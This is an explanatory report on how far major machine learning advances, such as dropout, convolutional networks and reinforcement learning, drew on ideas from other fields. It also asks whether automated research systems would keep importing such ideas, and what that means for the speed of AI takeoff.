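# How often major machine learning advances came from ideas in other fields, and whether automated research would keep importing them

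## What it means for an idea to come from another field

Machine learning is the part of computer science that builds programs from examples. To make a program that tells cats from dogs, a programmer sets up a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*, and runs a procedure that finds good values for them from labeled pictures, instead of writing the rules by hand. The function together with its weights is a *model*. A *neural network* is a model whose function consists of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another, loosely as nerve cells do.

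*Training* is the search for good weights. The program runs the model on an example, compares the output with the right answer, computes how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this with the next example, often many millions of times. Researchers test the model on examples not used in training, because a model with enough weights can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones. They call this failure *overfitting*.

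Histories of machine learning trace many of its methods to other sciences. They credit thermodynamics for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step; animal psychology for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards; and the neuroscience of vision for convolutional networks, which process images. How much of the field's progress depended on such borrowing is partly a question of historical fact, but the answer also depends on what counts as an advance and what counts as coming from outside the field.

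An advance is *major* if researchers use it widely, if it brought a measured gain, or if later methods build on it. These criteria produce different lists of advances. A gain can be reported on the day of publication, but methods that build on the idea may take ten years to appear.

### Kinds of origin

A *direct import* takes a worked-out method, equation or algorithm from another field. For example, physicists published hybrid Monte Carlo, a method for drawing random samples, in 1987 for particle physics simulations, and Radford Neal used it with little change in his work on neural networks a few years later. In *loose inspiration*, an observation or analogy from another field prompts the work, but researchers develop the working method within machine learning. The usual example is the convolutional network, whose detectors of local features resemble what physiologists saw in the visual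 cortex of cats.

A *shared tool* is general mathematics or statistics that every quantitative field uses. Training a network relies on the chain rule of calculus, which would hardly count as an import from physics just because physicists use it too. In a *home-grown advance*, both the problem and the method arose inside machine learning. For example, batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network during training, and it addressed a problem that only people training deep networks had.

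*Independent rediscovery* means that two fields found the same method without any idea passing between them. For example, in 1982 the computer scientist Judea Pearl published belief propagation, a way of passing probabilities around a set of linked variables. Robert Gallager had used much the same computation in the early 1960s to correct errors in transmitted messages, but people noticed the match only in the 1990s.

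*Model Transfer in Science*, Herfeld's survey of work by philosophers of science, describes Paul Humphreys's distinction between formal and theoretical templates. A formal template, such as a power-law distribution, is a purely mathematical object with no tie to any scientific theory, while a theoretical template comes from a theory and brings a physical interpretation with it. Shared tools are formal templates, and many direct imports began as theoretical ones. The distinction is not sharp, however. Houkes and Zwart, whose work Herfeld discusses, traced the use of predator-prey equations in studies of how new technologies spread, and found that the equations kept a minimal interpretation of what their variables stood for.

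Humphreys also holds that analogy can help people find a transfer, but that the transfer is justified only if the template's assumptions hold in the new setting. Machine learning has a cruder check, the score on unseen examples, so a method can succeed even if the analogy behind it is poor biology or physics.

### Near and far fields

The *near fields* are statistics, optimization (the mathematics of finding the best value of a function) and the rest of computer science. The *far fields* include physics, psychology, neuroscience, control engineering (the design of systems that steer machines) and linguistics. This report separates them because machine learning researchers usually study the near fields as students and publish alongside people who work in them, so ideas spread between the fields without anyone looking for them.

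*Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used another way to divide research. It measured distance with OpenAlex, an open catalog that sorts papers into 4 domains, 26 fields, 252 subfields and about 4,500 topics. OpenAlex puts physics in the same domain as computer science, neuroscience in a second domain and psychology in a third, so by this measure thermodynamics is closer to machine learning than animal psychology is.

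People seem to agree roughly on how distant two fields are, but less on how deep an analogy between them is. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) had a language model score analogies between biomedical problems and other fields for distance (how far apart the fields were) and depth (how meaningful the correspondence was). Four biomedical AI researchers then compared high-scoring analogies with low-scoring ones. Excluding ties, their votes matched the model's ranking 89% of the time for distance and 60% of the time for depth. On depth, two people judging the same pair agreed less often than chance. The test used only 20 pairs for each measure, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that it is easier to judge how distant an idea's source is than how much of the idea carried over.

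### One method under several labels

Whether dropout, a 2012 method for reducing overfitting, came from another field depends heavily on the definition. For each training example, the program switches off each hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) with probability one half and trains only the remaining "thinned" network. This keeps units from relying on particular other units to correct their errors. A network with *n* hidden units contains 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible thinned networks, all sharing one set of weights.

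Training multiplies a unit's output *y* by *r*, which is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so the average of *ry* is *py*. After training, the program keeps all the units and multiplies their outgoing weights by *p*. This preserves the average signal and approximates a vote among all the thinned networks.

The gains were large. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) cut the error rate on a standard speech benchmark from 22.7% to 19.7%. On a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, they cut it from 48.6% to 42.4%. The best earlier result was 45.7%.

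Geoffrey Hinton explained the origin of dropout in a Reddit question session in August 2016, and a Korean blog post, *제프리 힌튼* (2016), reproduces his answer. In about 2004, Radford Neal suggested to Hinton that the brain might be so big because it learns a large collection of models at once. Soon afterward, Hinton asked a bank teller why the tellers kept changing, and guessed that rotating them made it harder for employees to conspire in fraud. He thought that removing random units might similarly prevent what he called conspiracies among neurons. He tried it, "rather sloppily", found it no better than an ordinary penalty on large weights, and forgot about it. In 2011, the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou gave a talk in Toronto about the role of sex in evolution. As Hinton heard it, the whole point of sexual reproduction was to break up sets of genes that had adapted to work together.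 Hinton returned to his earlier idea and got it to work with his students.

The published papers give a different impression, and they also differ from one another. In the 2012 paper, the evolutionary theory appears only in the last paragraph, as an "intriguing similarity", after a comparison with bagging, a technique from statistics that averages models fitted to different random samples of the data. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, presented the theory near the front as a motivation. Their discussion of related work describes dropout as an extension of denoising autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reconstruct an input from a noisy copy. Frazier-Logue and Hanson (2018), in *Dropout is a special case of the stochastic delta rule*, argued that the method was not new. Hanson had published a more general rule in 1990, in which every weight is a random quantity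 with its own mean and spread. Hanson has an obvious stake in that argument, but the 1990 date is not in doubt.

If we classify dropout by its inventor's recollection, it is a loose inspiration from a far field. A reader who looks only at the algorithm would more likely call it a descendant of model averaging, from the near field of statistics, or a home-grown extension of denoising autoencoders. On Frazier-Logue and Hanson's account, it is a rediscovery within neural network research rather than between two fields. Direct import from biology is the only label that can't be defended, because the algorithm contains no equation from population genetics.

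How often major advances came from other fields therefore depends on whether inspiration counts. Suppose a list of ten major advances has two direct imports and five that, like dropout, were only inspired by another field. The imported share is 20% if only direct imports count and 70% if inspiration counts too.

### Testing a claim of origin

To judge whether a method came from another field or was only linked to it afterward, it helps to ask whether its inventors knew the outside work, whether they used ideas from it in the method, and whether the method would have appeared soon without it.

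Citations and recollections are evidence of what the inventors knew. Dropout passes this test because the 2012 paper cites the evolutionary theory and Hinton remembered the talk on evolution. But he gave his account five years after the talk and about twelve after the visit to the bank, and he warned that Papadimitriou "may not have said it quite like that". The order of events also matters. Hinton had already tried random removal in 2004, so the talk could have revived the idea but cannot have been its source.

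Finding out whether a method took content from another field requires comparing the two works, because a citation alone is weak evidence. Jung and colleagues did this on a large scale. They took papers from 2010 to 2025 in highly cited venues across all 26 OpenAlex fields, and collected the works that those papers cited from unrelated topics. A language model kept a pair only if the two problems shared a structure and the citing paper used, or could use, the cited contribution. For example, diffusion models share a structure with a 1997 physics paper by Jarzynski because both involve a conversion, from complicated data to a simple distribution in diffusion models and from one equilibrium state to another in Jarzynski's physical system. The filter removed about 91% of the pairs, mostly because the citing paper mentioned the other work only as background. A further check tested whether the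 citing paper really used the cited work, and its results agreed closely with a human annotator's.

That filter is sensible, and it implies that raw counts of citations between fields overstate borrowing many times over. However, Jung and colleagues count structure as shared with as few as two matching objects and one relation between them. The filter also cannot detect ideas borrowed without a citation, such as the one Hinton got from the bank teller.

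The hardest thing to establish is whether a method would have been found without the outside idea. The best evidence is indirect. If other people were close to the same method, or had already found it, the outside idea was probably not essential. The history of dropout suggests this, since adding noise to the inputs of autoencoders dates from 2008 and Hanson's rule from 1990. Yet Hanson's rule was in print for 22 years before dropout appeared, and Hinton had already had the central idea and shelved it after one weak result. The 2011 talk gave him a reason to try harder, which may have mattered a good deal but would be missed by a count of imported methods.

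### Automated research and takeoff speed

Machine learning researchers increasingly use AI for parts of their own work. In an *automated research system*, AI agents propose machine learning experiments, run them, score the results and choose the next experiments with little human help. These agents are language models that can write code, run it and act on the results. The *scorer* is the measure the system uses to decide which results to keep.

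The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a very simple automated research system in March 2026. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) lists its parts: one file that the agent may change, one measurable score, and a fixed time limit for each experiment. The file held 630 lines of code for training a small language model. In two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training time. The same changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Critics replied that AutoML, an older family of tools for tuning models automatically, already worked in much the same way. But AutoML tends to choose changes through random variation or simulated evolution, whereas Karpathy's agent could read research papers and form a hypothesis.

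Larger systems run several agents in parallel. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, while two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods. Agents that started without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches.

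*Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI capability grows once AI does most of the work of improving AI. It is separate from timelines, which are about when advanced AI will arrive. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, describes a slow takeoff as capabilities growing steadily over months or years, for instance by a constant percentage each year. In a fast takeoff, the growth rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

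In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on a July 2025 workshop where specialists could not agree on whether automation would make AI progress accelerate or level off. They write that full automation could bring a rapid expansion if no persistent bottleneck emerges.

A shortage of ideas from other fields could be a bottleneck for automated research. If major advances regularly need something from physics or psychology, a system that looks only at machine learning might use up the improvements within its reach and then stall, however many experiments it ran. It would lose little if other fields have contributed mostly vocabulary and encouragement. The system could also look beyond machine learning, since language models train on text from every science and an agent can search the literature of any field. But it would find only what other sciences have already discovered,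 and once it had used that up, it would have to wait for new *spillovers*, meaning progress in one field caused by research in another. Those would arrive at the pace of the other fields, which automating machine learning research does not by itself change.

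## Three views of where progress comes from and what automation would change

A forecast of how automated research will affect takeoff speed depends on how much machine learning owed to other fields, whether automated systems would keep drawing on those fields, and how much progress would suffer if they did not. There are three main views. Some people think that outside ideas were essential, so progress would slow under *narrow* systems, which look for improvements only within machine learning. Others think that the field mostly supplied its own ideas, so narrow systems would be enough. A third group thinks that borrowing mattered but that automation would increase it, because language models are trained on text from every field.

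Hardly anyone makes the whole argument, from the history of machine learning advances through the effects of automating research to the speed of takeoff. The best-known essays on the history do not discuss automated research, and people who argue about takeoff speed rarely ask where particular methods came from. Making the whole argument therefore requires combining arguments that different people made for different purposes, and the steps connecting them often have little support.

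### Outside ideas were essential

The historical part of this view starts from how hard it is to design an intelligent machine. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) argued that very few of the vast number of possible designs are likely to work. The human brain is the only proof that any design works, so it makes sense to study how the brain does it. Hassabis and his three coauthors all worked at DeepMind, the AI company he co-founded, and all had academic posts in neuroscience or psychology.

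"Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence" describes two ways in which the brain can help: it can suggest new algorithms and support existing ones. If an algorithm performs disappointingly but neuroscientists find that the brain relies on it, engineers have a reason to keep working on it. A count of imported methods would miss this support, because only the confidence in the method comes from another field. Hinton similarly returned to dropout after hearing a talk on evolution.

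One of their examples is elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 method for networks that learn several tasks in turn. Ordinarily, training on a second task overwrites weights that are important for the first. Neuroscientists had found that when animals learn, some of the connections between their nerve cells become harder to change, which seems to protect what the animals already know. Elastic weight consolidation pulls each weight back toward its old value, more strongly for weights that mattered more to the earlier task. The inspiration is loose, since the idea of protecting some connections more than others came from biology but the formula did not.

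Hassabis and colleagues conceded that this was the usual pattern. Neuroscience's past contributions, they wrote, "rarely involved a simple transfer of full-fledged solutions". More often, it raised questions and gave researchers a first lead. Some of their attributions are open to doubt. They traced dropout to the randomness with which neurons fire, whereas Hinton recalled getting the idea from a bank's staffing and a theory about sex. They also defined neuroscience to include psychology and the study of behavior, which makes its contribution larger.

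*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) went further and called neuroscience an "essential driver" of progress in AI. Its 27 authors, who include the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, thought that borrowing from neuroscience had become much rarer, and that what remained often relied on decades-old findings. They suggested this was partly because few people train in both fields. That shortage might explain why decades passed between the discovery of how the visual cortex is organized and the use of convolutional networks.

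In reply to the common objection that engineers don't study birds to build better planes, Zador and colleagues pointed out that the pioneers of aviation did. They added that AI researchers are trying to match human abilities, whereas aircraft designers aren't trying to match those of birds. An engineer who wanted a machine to fly through dense forest and land on a branch would do well to study birds closely. Zador and colleagues proposed a similar test for AI, in which an artificial animal, such as a dam-building beaver, must behave just like the living one.

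They also wrote that a growing number of researchers doubted that scaling up existing methods would be enough. Language models have improved enormously since 2022, largely through scale, which counts against that doubt. Their improvement is weaker evidence against the claim about physical skills, which the proposed test measures. The article is a case for funding research and training, and most of its authors work in the field that would receive the money. It makes no prediction about automated research.

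Statistics on scientific papers offer broader support for the value of distant ideas. Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, analyzed 17.9 million papers from all fields. They took every pair of journals cited together in a paper's reference list and compared how often that pair occurred across the literature with how often it occurred when they shuffled the citations at random. The comparison gave each pair a score,

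*z* = (observed count − average shuffled count) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts.

A pair with a negative *z* appears less often than expected by chance. They then sorted papers by whether the paper's median pair was more or less conventional than that of most papers, and by whether the 10th percentile of its pairs' *z* scores was negative. They counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited eight years after publication.

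| Hits per 100 papers, 1990–2000 | Includes unusual pairs | Few or no unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional overall | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| Less conventional overall | 5.33 | 2.05 |

The most successful papers combined a very conventional base with a few unusual journal pairings. Papers that were unusual throughout did little better than average. This pattern fits a field that develops its own methods and occasionally takes something from far away, but it doesn't support borrowing as much as possible. Journal pairs that cross disciplines also aren't necessarily unusual, since only 40.1% of them in the 1990s were rarer than chance would predict.

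To measure novelty, Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, built a model that used past papers to estimate which keywords, and which cited journals, would appear together the following year. A paper was surprising if the model had given its combination a low probability. Among biomedical papers, those with the most surprising combinations of both keywords and journals were about five times as likely as a random paper to be among the 10% most cited of their year. Surprising combinations of journals mattered more than surprising combinations of keywords.

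Shi and Evans also looked at who wrote the surprising papers. Authors with varied careers and teams with mixed backgrounds did somewhat better than others. The strongest predictor, however, was what Shi and Evans call an expedition, in which scientists from one field publish a solution to a problem in a distant one. The most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as random papers to be hits. Such expeditions resemble the usual story of a physicist or psychologist who brings a method to machine learning.

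But the evidence is not enough to establish this view. Shi and Evans studied biomedicine, physics and patents, not machine learning, and they did not test whether expeditions cause breakthroughs. They also examined only published papers, which leaves out the many odd combinations that reviewers rejected. For patents, they found no significant link between expeditions and impact. Their explanation is that patent examiners do not enforce the boundaries between fields, so inventors routinely search widely. Machine learning may be closer to patents than to biomedicine in this respect, because a good benchmark score can win acceptance for a method from any field.

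Other studies have also reached conflicting conclusions about whether crossing fields helps. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* reports earlier work on Dutch physics in which interdisciplinary programs had less impact than programs at the core of the discipline, although the gap narrowed when the researchers used relative measures of impact.

This history implies a slowdown only if one adds an argument about search. An automated system with a good scorer would quickly find the best designs close to its starting point. If working designs are as sparse as Hassabis and colleagues believe, few would be nearby, and small improvements in the score would not lead the system to the next group. The inference is reasonable, but neither they nor Zador and colleagues drew it.

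The closest thing to a defense of the last step comes from an older dispute about whether one AI could outgrow the rest of civilization. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger summarized the economist Robin Hanson's position as "The power is in the culture". In this view, an AI's ability depends on knowledge built up by a whole society, so it could not leave that society far behind. They disagreed and pointed to AlphaZero, a program that far exceeded human play in Go. But Go has fixed rules and a perfect scorer, so the example shows little about research in which nobody knows in advance what to measure.

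### The field supplies itself

People who hold this view accept that AI researchers talk about brains and physics, but doubt that the talk produced the methods. The cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman made this case about neuroscience in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024). He argued that nobody can "just look" at a brain and read off the principles of how it works, because a recording of nerve cells means little without a hypothesis about what the cells are computing. In his account, ideas mostly went from AI to neuroscience.

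If Gershman is right about the direction of influence, a resemblance between an algorithm and the brain is poor evidence that the algorithm was borrowed from neuroscience. Neuroscientists may see the resemblance because they used the algorithm to interpret the brain. Hassabis and colleagues themselves describe a study that took more than 30 network designs from AI and tested how well each explained activity in the visual areas of human and monkey brains.

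Gershman thinks convergence is a better guide than inspiration. When engineers and neuroscientists arrive at the same algorithm from different directions, that is a sign that the algorithm is good. This is close to the second kind of help that Hassabis and colleagues described, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to. But convergence can only confirm an algorithm that engineers already have. It could help an automated system decide which of its ideas to pursue, but the system would still have to come up with them.

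The computer scientist Richard Sutton is usually cited for the idea that AI does not need insight from outside the field. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years, the most successful methods were general ones that could use more computation as it became cheaper. In his account, researchers build their knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helps at first and is satisfying to them, but the gains level off. Others then overtake them by using search or learning on a much larger scale.

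Sutton gave four examples. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, when programs also learned through self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes with deep networks. He concluded that we should build into machines only the methods that let them make discoveries, and leave out what we have discovered ourselves.

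The Gradient's *Shape, Symmetries, and Structure* describes a more recent case of the same pattern. Rotating a photograph doesn't change what object it shows, and mathematicians can use the theory of symmetry groups to design a network whose layers respect that fact exactly. According to the article, the most common approach is still to train an ordinary network on enough data, including altered copies of the examples, so that it learns to handle rotation. More generally, mathematically principled designs have recently brought only marginal gains, while scale has brought new abilities. The article nevertheless predicts that more fields, including biology and pure mathematics, will become relevant, in part because they can help explain how trained networks work.

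Sutton's essay supports a narrower claim than people often take from it. He argues against building in knowledge about a task, such as how grandmasters think about chess. He does not discuss whether general methods came from other fields, and they can. He writes that modern vision networks keep only convolution and certain kinds of invariance, and Zador and colleagues credit convolution to studies of the cat's visual cortex. Sutton also helped develop temporal-difference learning, a method of learning from successive predictions, which Hassabis and colleagues trace to experiments on animal conditioning.

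This view extends to automation more easily than the previous one. If progress comes from general methods and large amounts of computation, an automated research system has most of what it needs. Automated research is itself a form of search. Karpathy's agent is an example, although the modest speedups it found are much smaller advances than a new kind of network. Neither Gershman nor Sutton made this argument about automated research.

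Drawing conclusions about takeoff speed is harder. If Sutton is right that computation matters most, automating the search for ideas may speed up progress less than it seems, because a million artificial researchers would still have to share the same chips. Someone who expects a fast takeoff from narrow systems therefore needs two claims that are in tension. Ideas must be plentiful enough within machine learning for a narrow system to find them, and they must matter enough, compared with hardware, that finding them faster would speed up progress a lot.

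### A language model has read every field

On the last view, history shows that ideas from distant fields matter, but they were scarce because people spend years learning one field and seldom learn two. Zador and colleagues wanted to train more scientists in both neuroscience and AI for this reason. A language model already has some knowledge of both, so a research system built on such a model could make connections that no person had the background to make.

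The physicist Matthew Schwartz gives the fullest recent statement of this view in *BootLoops* (2026). He observes that exact methods for a calculation often exist, but in a field far from the problem. For example, particle physicists have elaborate techniques for simplifying the integrals that describe colliding particles. Biologists who compare possible evolutionary trees need integrals of the same mathematical kind, but usually estimate them by random sampling. Schwartz writes that few people know both fields, while a large language model knows both "and every other field". He used the model Claude to build a collection of programs that transfer such methods between fields.

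Schwartz compared the opportunity to a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains a set of points and everything between them. If the points are existing discoveries, the hull contains every pairing of a method from one field with a question from another. Even if each of the OpenAlex catalog's 252 subfields had only one method and one question, they would allow 252 × 251 = 63,252 pairings. Schwartz said explicitly that filling in the hull does not expand its boundary.

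His argument supports the middle of the chain, that models can carry methods between fields, but mainly for calculations whose answers a program can check. A person chose the targets and set the standards, and none of the four kinds of calculation is a way of training better AI. Schwartz also stressed that noticing a connection is only part of the work. The particle physics calculations alone required about a hundred new programs. Anthropic, which makes Claude, funded the project.

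Others had made parts of the argument before. In July 2024, Simon Willison's Weblog quoted the journalist Benj Edwards, who described fields as walls that keep ideas apart and said that language models could help break them down. He expected people to make the breakthroughs, with models as translators. In January 2026, Slashdot summarized an interview in which Kevin Weil of OpenAI said that GPT-5 had read essentially every paper of the past 30 years and could bring together analogies from unrelated disciplines. In the same article, the statistician Nikita Zhivotovskiy said that, in his experience, models mainly combined existing results, sometimes incorrectly.

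A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, suggested that models might be better at combining ideas than at inventing them because they learn from human writing, and connecting ideas within that writing should be easier for them than going beyond it. The astrophysicist Shirley Ho (2026) doubts that general models are the best tool. In an essay for *Dædalus*, she proposed a purpose-built "polymathic" model that would learn from many kinds of scientific data as well as from the knowledge of each discipline. If she is right, training on a vast range of text is not enough, and the increase in borrowing would not come until someone builds such models.

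The best-known objection is that models had been trained on vast amounts of text for years but had produced little new from it. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) repeats the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's question of why no model had made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel reasoned that a moderately intelligent person who had memorized so much would surely notice, for instance, that two facts about symptoms pointed to a cure. As of February 2025, he had heard no good answer.

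The premise is now out of date. Schwartz mentions almost exactly the kind of counterexample Patel asked for. Robin, a system of several AI agents, searched the literature and proposed a drug for dry macular degeneration, an eye disease, and laboratory experiments then supported the proposal. But it is still useful to ask why such connections were slow to come, because the answer affects how much borrowing to expect.

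One answer, from Gwern Branwen's essay *AI Daydreaming*, is that a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it cannot learn from its own attempts and move beyond its first guesses. Branwen compares the model to a person with amnesia who cannot form new memories, and knows of no such person who produced major new work. Another answer is that people are also slow to connect things they already know. Breeders practiced artificial selection for thousands of years before Darwin and Wallace proposed that a similar process occurs in nature.

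If AI does become able to import ideas from other fields, the change could be sudden. Human researchers usually master one field before moving into another, but a language model trains on papers from all of them at once. Some people have therefore argued that a model good enough to improve a network's design using machine learning alone would be about equally able to do so using ideas from neuroscience. On this view, there would be no long period in which AI did only narrow research. The argument assumes that useful research ability appears all at once. So far, AI has taken over research piece by piece, starting with tuning and coding, which required little from other fields.

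### Where the views part

| | Outside ideas were essential | The field supplies itself | A model has read every field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did outside ideas do the work? | Yes | Seldom | Yes |
| How often? | Often, or at the decisive moments | Rarely | Often, and less than they could have |
| Do AI systems borrow? | Not if they are narrow | They don't need to | Yes, more than people do |
| Does fast progress need borrowing? | Yes | No | Yes, and automation would supply it |

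Hassabis and colleagues and Gershman all accept that engineers rarely got a finished method from the brain. Their disagreement on the first question is partly about whether to credit an advance to the lead that started the project or to the years of engineering that followed.

The percentage of major advances that came from other fields could understate how much those advances mattered. Suppose one major advance in ten came from outside, but several of the other nine built on it. An automated research system limited to machine learning could then do well for years and still depend on an idea it could not produce.

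Whether AI systems borrow ideas from other fields depends on what they try as well as what they know. A model may be able to explain a technique from control engineering and still never try it, if small adjustments to existing code raise the score more reliably. Schwartz's project shows what a model can do when a person asks it to look in other fields, but an automated research system has to decide to look there itself.

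The last question stays open even if historians agree about the others. People may have needed physics to find a method that a machine could find by running many experiments, much as different fields have rediscovered each other's methods. The answer also depends on what counts as fast progress. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from a model's abilities to the making of better models, while others reserve it for stronger feedback. People on all sides of the argument about borrowing can accept recursive self-improvement in the weaker sense. They disagree about whether the feedback would stay strong once a system had used up the improvements it could find within machine learning.

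## Reinforcement learning: psychology and control theory

Reinforcement learning is a good case for testing the three views because its founders have described where they got their ideas. In this kind of learning, a program in some *state* chooses an action, receives a number as its *reward*, and moves to a new state. It tries to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, without being told which action would have been right. A checkers program, for instance, may learn that it has lost only when the game ends, and must then work out which moves caused the loss.

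The 2024 Turing Award went to Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton for laying the foundations of reinforcement learning. The Association for Computing Machinery, which gives the award, wrote that observations from psychology motivated their work in the early 1980s and that the theory of Markov decision processes, which comes from control theory, gave them their mathematics (ACM, 2025). In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto trace the field to three lines of work that came together only in the late 1980s: trial-and-error learning, optimal control and temporal-difference learning.

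### Trial and error

The psychologist Edward Thorndike, who experimented on cats and other animals, stated the principle of trial-and-error learning in 1911 and called it the law of effect. An animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in a given situation if the response brings satisfaction, and less likely if it brings discomfort. Alan Turing sketched a computer version in 1948. His "pleasure-pain system" would make random choices, keep them after a pleasure signal and cancel them after a pain signal. In the early 1960s, Donald Michie described a tic-tac-toe player made of matchboxes, one for each position, with colored beads for the possible moves. The operator drew a bead to choose each move, and added or removed beads after the game as reward or punishment.

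Work of this kind then became rare. In his memoir *Reinforcement Learning*, which shares the textbook's main title, Barto (2019) blamed this partly on researchers confusing trial and error with error correction. In error correction, the program is given the right answer and measures how far off it was, while in trial and error it gets only a grade. The electrical engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published an influential error-correcting rule in 1960, but compared it to a boss who looks for a better worker by trial and error. Many researchers thought they were studying Thorndike's kind of learning when they were studying error correction.

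A hypothesis about neurons revived the subject. In 1972, A. Harry Klopf, a physiologist who worked for the US Air Force, proposed that each neuron is a hedonist that changes its connections to get more of a local kind of pleasure and less of a local kind of pain. A group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst took on a project to assess the idea. Barto worked on it as a postdoctoral researcher, and Sutton joined as a graduate student with a psychology degree. The project's final report to the Air Force, *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence* (Barto and Sutton, 1981), covers the three years from September 1977. Barto and Sutton reviewed earlier research, found that AI had mostly neglected learning from reward, and decided that Klopf's idea was promising. They later dedicated their textbook to his memory.

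### Bellman's equation

Control engineers in the 1950s had what looked like a different problem. They wanted to steer a system, such as an aircraft, so as to maximize some measure of its behavior over time. The applied mathematician Richard Bellman approached this by giving each state a *value*, the total reward that the best possible decisions would earn from there on average. *Bellman's equation* ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

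*V*(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> [*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ<sub>*s′*</sub> *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*)].

Here *r*(*s*, *a*) is the expected reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the action leads to state *s′*. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A problem with these states, actions, rewards and probabilities is called a *Markov decision process*.

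Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and a robot in a corridor earns a reward of 1 for stepping through the door at the end and nothing for any other step. The square next to the door has a value of 1, the square before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. *Dynamic programming*, Bellman's method, computes these values by working backward from the end.

Dynamic programming requires knowing all the probabilities in advance and visiting every state. Backgammon has about 10<sup>20</sup> states, and Barto recalls estimating that a single pass through them would have taken the fastest computers of the early 1990s more than 1,000 years. An animal experiences events only in the order they happen and does not know the probabilities. These differences help explain why few people thought dynamic programming had anything to do with learning.

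### Learning from the next prediction

Arthur Samuel of IBM used an idea close to Bellman's in a checkers program he published in 1959. The program scored board positions with a formula and looked several moves ahead, then adjusted the formula to bring the current position's score closer to the score of the positions it expected to reach. This let it improve its scoring before the game was over. Bellman's equation links a state to its successors in much the same way, but Barto and his colleagues have found no publication in which either man cites the other. Barto attributes this to early AI researchers having too little contact with control engineers.

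Samuel did not mention animal learning either. He seems to have got the idea from Claude Shannon, who had suggested in 1950 that a chess program might improve by adjusting the function it used to evaluate positions. But psychologists had a related concept, *secondary reinforcement*, in which a signal that regularly comes before food begins to act as a reward itself. In 1978, Sutton built on theories of animal learning and Klopf's ideas to describe learning rules driven by the change from one prediction to the next. He and Barto recognized the connection to Samuel's work only afterward.

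Sutton's work extended a theory of classical conditioning, the process by which an animal learns that a signal, such as a tone, predicts an event, such as a puff of air to the eye. In 1968 Leon Kamin reported an effect known as *blocking*. If an animal has already learned that a tone predicts the event, and the experimenter then presents the tone and a light together before the event, the animal learns little about the light. Animals without the earlier training learn about the light normally. The light and the event occur together equally often in both groups, so simple association cannot explain the difference.

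Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn only when events surprise them. In the *Rescorla-Wagner rule*, each signal has an associative strength, and the strength of the light changes on each trial by

Δ*V*<sub>light</sub> = α(*R* − *V*<sub>total</sub>),

where *V*<sub>total</sub> is the combined strength of all the signals present, *R* is the most strength that the event can support, and α is a small step size. Let *R* be 1 and α be 0.1. After long training with the tone alone, the tone's strength is 1. When the light joins it, the total is already 1, the error is 0, and the light gains nothing. For an animal that starts with both signals at 0, the first error is 1, so the tone and the light each gain 0.1. They share the strength equally and end at 0.5 each.

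This rule is almost identical to Widrow and Hoff's. Barto and Sutton were the first to point this out, in 1981, which suggests that the engineers and the psychologists had arrived at it separately. The rule treats a whole trial as one step, so it cannot represent the timing of events within a trial. It also cannot explain why an animal that has learned that a tone predicts food will then respond to a light that predicts only the tone.

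*Temporal-difference learning* handles both by making a correction at every moment. The *temporal-difference error* is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*).

The program then adds αδ to *V*(*s*). With a step size of 0.1, a discount of 0.9, a reward of 0, a current value of 0.5 and a next value of 1, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the new value is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.54. The Rescorla-Wagner rule would give an error of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and lower the value to 0.45, because no reward arrived. The temporal-difference rule raises the value because the next state has a higher expected reward than the current one.

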